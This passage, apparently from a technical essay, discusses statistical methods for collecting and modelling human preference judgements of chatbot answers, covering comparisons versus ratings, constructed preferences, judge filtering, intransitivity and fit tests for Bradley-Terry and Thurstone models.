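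*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that chains are worse in general when developers choose the pairs in advance. It also shows that a sparse network of comparisons works about as well as comparing every pair, provided each item is compared with a few others from across the whole list. In three experiments with online workers, comparing all pairs gave the best results and a chain the worst. A sensible plan is to start with varied pairs and later concentrate on items that seem close in value, while still comparing some that are far apart.

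Adaptive pairing can also change the ranking when judges disagree. If judges split evenly into two camps over a pair, it looks like a near-tie, and a rule based on p(1 − p) will keep selecting it. In the earlier example where B won more often but A had the higher average value, A overtook B once judges compared the two 1.5 times as often as the other pairs. An adaptive rule would favour that pair, so the choice of rule could determine which of the two ranks higher.

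### Ratings or comparisons

Comparisons aren't affected by differences in how judges use a scale, but a rating can carry more information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* tested the trade-off on seven tasks, with 100 online workers for each. The researchers randomly assigned workers to compare items or to give numbers, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

| Task | Errors in comparisons | Errors in converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
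|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

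The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed. Comparisons were faster in every task and had fewer errors in six of the seven. The exception was the tagline task, which is probably the most similar to judging the quality of a chatbot's answer.

The researchers also fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time in three tasks. The average squared error from comparisons was much smaller for distances (0.17 against 0.33), slightly smaller for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). Comparisons also gave better rankings in all three tasks.

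The paper proves that, under Thurstone-type noise, the error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as judgements accumulate. The better format therefore depends on the noise in each judgement and the spread of the true values, and doesn't change with the size of the study. Developers can measure the noise in a small pilot. They should also measure how long each judgement takes, because comparing two long answers means reading both.

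Goldberger and Rudi assume that a comparison uses two or three times as much of the budget as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In their simulations, a random rating is correct 75% of the time and a random comparison 85%. The task is to select the best few of 10 to 160 items with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Their algorithm chooses each judgement according to how much it should reduce serious selection mistakes.

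The adaptive algorithm spent most of the first half of its budget on ratings, then moved to comparisons of items near the cutoff. Using ratings alone lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much value as this mixture. When comparisons cost twice as much as ratings, using comparisons alone was about as good as the mixture. Raising the cost of a comparison from two to three times that of a rating increased the loss by 57–167% for comparisons alone but by only 43–88% for the mixture. A simple plan that spent half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons was also competitive, although the adaptive algorithm beat it in 22 of 24 settings.

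Adaptive methods have to wait for results before choosing the next question, which is inconvenient when many judges work at once. Splitting the budget into 32 rounds increased the loss by 5–8%, while using four rounds increased it by 31–145%. Goldberger and Rudi also tested judges who differed in accuracy, which raised the loss by up to 17%. Their simulation, like the Dublin one, gives all judges the same underlying values.

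### More pairs, more judges or more repeats

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer one chatbot to another, and can collect only 1,000 judgements. They record each choice as +1 or −1, and the chatbots are evenly matched overall, so the variance of a single choice is 1. Suppose 0.2 of this variance comes from differences between prompts, 0.3 from stable differences between judges on the same prompt, and 0.5 from each judge's own inconsistency. Then two judges disagree on 40% of prompts, and a judge who sees the same prompt again contradicts their earlier choice 25% of the time, as in the earlier example.

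With N prompts, J judges per prompt and R verdicts from each judge, the variance of the average choice is

0.2/N + 0.3/(NJ) + 0.5/(NJR)

if no judge sees more than one prompt. The standard error of the win rate is half the square root of this.

| How developers spend 1,000 judgements | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one judge each | 1.6 points |
| 250 prompts, four judges each | 2.0 points |
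| 250 prompts, one judge each, four verdicts | 2.5 points |

New prompts reduce all three kinds of variation, new judges reduce two, and repeat judgements reduce only one. Adding prompts is therefore the best way to estimate an overall win rate, unless prompts are expensive to produce. If developers care about only one particular pair of answers, variation between prompts doesn't matter, and they should recruit as many different judges as possible.

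The same reasoning favours new pairs for training a reward model, and new pairs also cover more kinds of answer. Developers who collect several verdicts on a pair should keep them separate. For a near-tie, a majority vote of three independent verdicts carries only 2.25 times as much information as one verdict, while the three kept separate carry three times as much.

Developers can also choose who answers each question. In the model that gives each judge a sensitivity γ, a verdict provides γ²p(1 − p) units of information about the gap, so when two items are equally valuable, a judge who is half as sensitive provides a quarter as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* describes methods that choose the pair and the judge together. If judges have different values, though, these methods may send most questions to those who agree with the majority, because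 the model treats them as the most sensitive.

A few repeats are still worth collecting, because single verdicts from different judges on different prompts can't separate disagreement between judges from inconsistency within a judge. Developers could use 800 judgements on new prompts and the other 200 to repeat a random 100 of those prompts, once with the original judge and once with a new one. Estimating the win rate from only the first 800 verdicts would raise its standard error from 1.6 to 1.8 points, but the repeats would let developers estimate persistent disagreement with a standard error of about 0.13, just precise enough to distinguish the assumed value of 0.3 from zero.

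## Is there one true value behind the judgements?

The definition of latent value assumes that every answer has a true value, which judges sometimes misread. But "true value" could mean a property of the answer, a summary of a population's preferences, a value that differs from judge to judge, or a verdict that people form only when asked. The best answer can differ between these meanings, so a choice that is an error under one may be correct under another.

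### Four meanings of "true value"

The case that the true value is a property of the item is strongest when researchers can check that value without asking the judges. When online workers compared the areas of circles, their answers were right or wrong regardless of what they believed. Similarly, a false deadline in an answer about tax is false even if every judge misses it. Overall quality is harder to treat this way, because researchers can count an answer's errors and words but can't look up how much weight to give errors relative to length.

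Researchers can summarise a population's preferences even if the items have no single true value. They only need to choose a population, a question and a rule for combining the replies. The summary is a sensible target for a developer who wants to please as many users as possible. The choice of rule matters because the Borda count behind a pooled score and the average value can put different items first.

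In matters of taste, it makes sense to say that an item can have a different value for each judge. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, and both make the same choices again months later, neither is making a mistake. Judges can still make mistakes, but only by choosing against their own preferences.

Judges may also have no settled value for an item until someone asks about it. This is most plausible when the question is complicated or new to them, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a request they have never thought about. They then have to weigh whatever considerations the wording brings to mind.

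In the first example, A was accurate but long, C was concise but wrong, and B was reasonably good on both criteria. The best answer depends on the meaning:

| Meaning of "true value" | Best answer |
|---|---|
| A property of the item, if that property is accuracy | A |
| The average value across the three judges | B |
| A value relative to each judge | A for judge 1, C for judge 2, B for judge 3 |
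| A verdict formed when someone asks | Depends on the question |

Suppose judge 3's weight on accuracy is w instead of a fixed 0.5. A is then worth 3w, B is always worth 2, and C is worth 3(1 − w). A is best if w is above 2/3, C is best if w is below 1/3, and B is best in between. Judge 3 will therefore prefer A if a form that starts by asking about errors raises w to 0.7, and C if a form that starts by asking about reading time lowers w to 0.3.

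Different ways of summarizing a population's values can also put different answers first. If 60% of users were like judge 1 and 40% like judge 2, a majority would prefer A to each of the other answers, but B would have the highest average value (2.0, against 1.8 for A).

Some questions may have several good answers and no best one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to value-laden local questions as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two of the answers.

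That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Two answers can also both be acceptable even if one is better. The participants' written reasons, some of which reflected different local or cultural perspectives, are better evidence that more than one answer can be right.

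### How the question can shape the preference

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people form preferences as they answer questions about them. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

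Much of that research concerns preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

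Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing produce different preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by also offering cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $2 and the riskier bet at $4. The researchers then offer $3 in place of either bet. If the person takes the $3 over the riskier bet, their $4 price was too high compared with their own choice. According to Slovic, 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences and 90% from the difference between choosing and pricing, mostly because people priced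 the riskier bet too high. People seem to focus more on the amounts of money and less on the odds when they name a price.

A similar effect occurs in choices that don't involve gambling. Slovic describes a study in which 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their replies implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important criterion more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another.

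If the same is true of chatbot answers, comparisons and marks may measure different things. Suppose that judge 3 gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 when choosing between answers, but 0.5 when marking them. Comparisons would then rank A first and marks would rank B first, and collecting more judgements in either format would not remove the disagreement.

Economists who set out to discredit preference reversals with better incentives and controls found them anyway, but two later studies eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic limits the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it does not imply that people lack a stable preference between a correct sum and an incorrect one.

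### Do judges of chatbots have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the data behind chatbots. They argue that developers should find out whether judges' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type of response | What the judge does | Suggested treatment | Cases in PRISM |
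|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or the task | Fix the form or screen the judges | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | Use it for training | 1 |

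The last column comes from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

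These counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 cases about greetings and other generic content were non-attitudes largely by definition.

The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. The paper's main text reports that 20% of pairs of ratings with very similar prompts differed by at least 15 points, while an appendix reports 55% at the same similarity threshold. The larger figure may include different answers to the same prompt, which a judge has good reason to rate differently.

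The second test used PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. It covered 100 judges and seven pairs of similar requests, giving 673 pairs of ratings. The researchers considered the two requests equivalent in three of the request pairs, but their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. In the other four, the researchers considered one request clearly more harmful, but judges rated it more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of 392 cases.

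One judge gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the requests' average ratings were 80 and 65, so many judges may have seen a real difference between them. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

Both tests used ratings, which can change because a judge uses the scale differently from one day to the next. Those differences don't affect comparisons, so these results may overstate how unstable the same people's comparisons would be.

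### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when developers remove inconsistent judges. They measured inconsistency without repeating any questions. Language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each judge and theme, the researchers computed

inconsistency = variance of the judge's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that judge's ratings

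They take a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the judge's ratings then vary as much within a theme as they do overall.

Judges below the median on this measure rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than judges above it. Removing the less consistent half would lower the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves rated the same number of requests, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

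The paper also reports that filtering judges changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five judges and used a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with drawing from all judges, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% may combine the two, because their sum, 28, is about 18.6% of 150 requests. In that case, filtering out the less consistent judges changed about 11% of the verdicts.

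The measure could also penalise careful judges. A privacy theme might include both a harmless question about how a school records grades and a request for help stealing medical records. If one judge rates these 5 and 95, their ratings vary a lot within the theme, while the ratings of a judge who gives 90 to anything involving privacy do not. If requests differ in harm as much within themes as between them, a judge who rated every request correctly, and would give the same ratings again, would score about 1.

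Filtering out inconsistent judges does not seem to remove any particular demographic group, because age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. But it would mostly remove the more permissive judges, because a judge's inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating. These judges may be careless, or they may judge each request on its details and find fewer of them harmful. Asking judges to rate the same requests again would help to distinguish these explanations.

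*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that models that took account of the individual judge predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. This suggests that some of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between judges, since pure noise would not improve predictions. All of the judges were in the United States, so the range of views may be wider elsewhere.

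Ghafouri and colleagues do not reject RLHF. They concede that many of its tasks probably draw on stable preferences, particularly tasks where the answers clearly differ in quality. They also accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. They did not test whether filtering or reweighting judges produces a better reward model, and the question remains open.

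### Can one person's preferences run in a circle?

A group's majority votes can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. If a single person's preferences formed a stable cycle, no set of latent values could fit even that person's judgements, since v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A) cannot hold.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported consistent and predictable cycles in individual choices, including choices between simple lotteries. One rule that produces them is to decide by the most important criterion unless the difference is small, and then to use the next one. Suppose A has three minor errors and a very friendly tone, B has two errors and a fairly friendly tone, and C has one error and a cold tone. A judge who cares most about errors but ignores a difference of one will pick A over B and B over C for their tone. But A has two more errors than C, so the judge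 will pick C over A.

People do not always repeat their choices, so researchers need a version of the rule that allows for this. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should also pick A over C at least half the time. A person can break this rule without ever having a circular preference. Someone who cares most about accuracy on some days, brevity on others and tone on the rest could have a consistent ranking on each day and still produce a cycle overall, just as three different judges can.

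A stricter test allows for priorities that change from day to day. On any day with a consistent ranking, one or two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" must hold. The rates of these three choices must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Three rates of two-thirds add up to 2, so changing priorities could explain them. Three rates of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

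Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed Tversky's data and later studies and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. They found that data from many studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with a mixture of ordinary rankings. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, including one by Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*.

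The dispute continues. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of the lottery task and reported that many individuals broke weak stochastic transitivity in the way Tversky's theory predicts. Both sides could be right, because people whose priorities change can break that rule without having a circular preference on any one occasion. There is little evidence for stable cycles, but a single fixed ranking does not describe everyone well. These experiments mostly used lotteries designed to produce intransitive choices, so they provide little evidence about how often judgements of chatbot answers are intransitive.

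### Testing whether one score per item fits

Researchers can also test a whole dataset for signs that one score per item is not enough. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for any model of the form

P(i beats j) = F(vᵢ − vⱼ)

where F is a curve that the researcher chooses in advance. The logistic curve gives Bradley-Terry and the normal curve gives Thurstone's Case V. The test has four steps:

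1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to one half, and use them to predict the win rate for every pair.
3. Use the other half to estimate how far the true win rates are from these predictions.
4. Simulate many datasets in which the model is true, and reject the model if the estimated distance exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The third step has to avoid mistaking random error for a poor fit. If item i wins Z of k comparisons in the second half and the model predicts a win rate of F, the pair contributes

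Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2FZ/k

On average, this equals the squared difference between the true win rate and F. Suppose i wins 7 of 10 comparisons and the model predicts 60%. Squaring the observed difference would give 0.01, but the formula gives 42/90 + 0.36 − 0.84 = −0.013. The contribution is negative because, with a true win rate of 60%, chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.024, more than the 0.01 observed. The test adds up these contributions over all pairs.

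When judges compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest typical error in win rates that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). With four times as many comparisons per pair, the test could reliably detect errors half as large.

Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where the items are chatbots, not single answers. They started with the chatbots that appeared most often and repeated the test with different random splits of the data. With small groups of chatbots, only about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, for both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. With 21 chatbots, about 60% did. They conclude that the models fit well for groups of about nine. This is less favourable than what Bradley found with taste tests, where the Bradley-Terry model usually fitted.

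The poor fit for 21 chatbots has several possible explanations. Users may want different things, or the chatbots' relative strengths may depend on the prompt. The researchers also recorded which answer came first, so a tendency to favour the first answer would worsen the model's fit even if all users agreed about quality.

The test examines one curve at a time, so a rejection might only mean that the curve was wrong. A simpler check covers every increasing curve. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the earlier example with hidden context, A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, so A should have beaten C at least 90% of the time, but it did so only 60% of the time. No model with one score per item and one shared curve can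 produce these rates. Thurstone's Case III could come close by giving A a very large dispersion, but that would treat a divided population as one judge looking at an ambiguous item.

Neither check works on typical reward-model data, because judges see only two answers to each prompt, and some gap in value between them will fit any win rate exactly. Makur and Singh's formula also needs at least two comparisons of a pair in the second half of the data, but developers often collect only one judgement per pair.

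### What a good fit would show

A good fit would show that, within the precision of the data, one number per item is enough to summarise how often these judges choose each item over the others. The scores could then predict the results of comparisons nobody has made, provided the judges and the question stay the same.

A good fit would not show that the judges agree. If two equally large groups of judges ranked the items in opposite orders, every pair would split evenly, and a model that gave every item the same score would fit perfectly.

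A model can fit the judgements well even if its scores don't measure quality. If all judges just preferred longer answers, the model could fit perfectly, but the latent value would measure length. There can also be a true value when the model fits poorly. Circles have areas, for example, even if judges comparing those areas favour whichever circle they see first.

Developers can get more direct evidence by changing the question. They could randomly split the judges into two groups and ask each for the same thing in different words, or have one group compare answers while the other marks them. They would then fit scores to each group's judgements separately. If the two sets of scores ranked the answers differently by more than random error could explain, at least one set would depend on how the developers had asked, even if both fit well.
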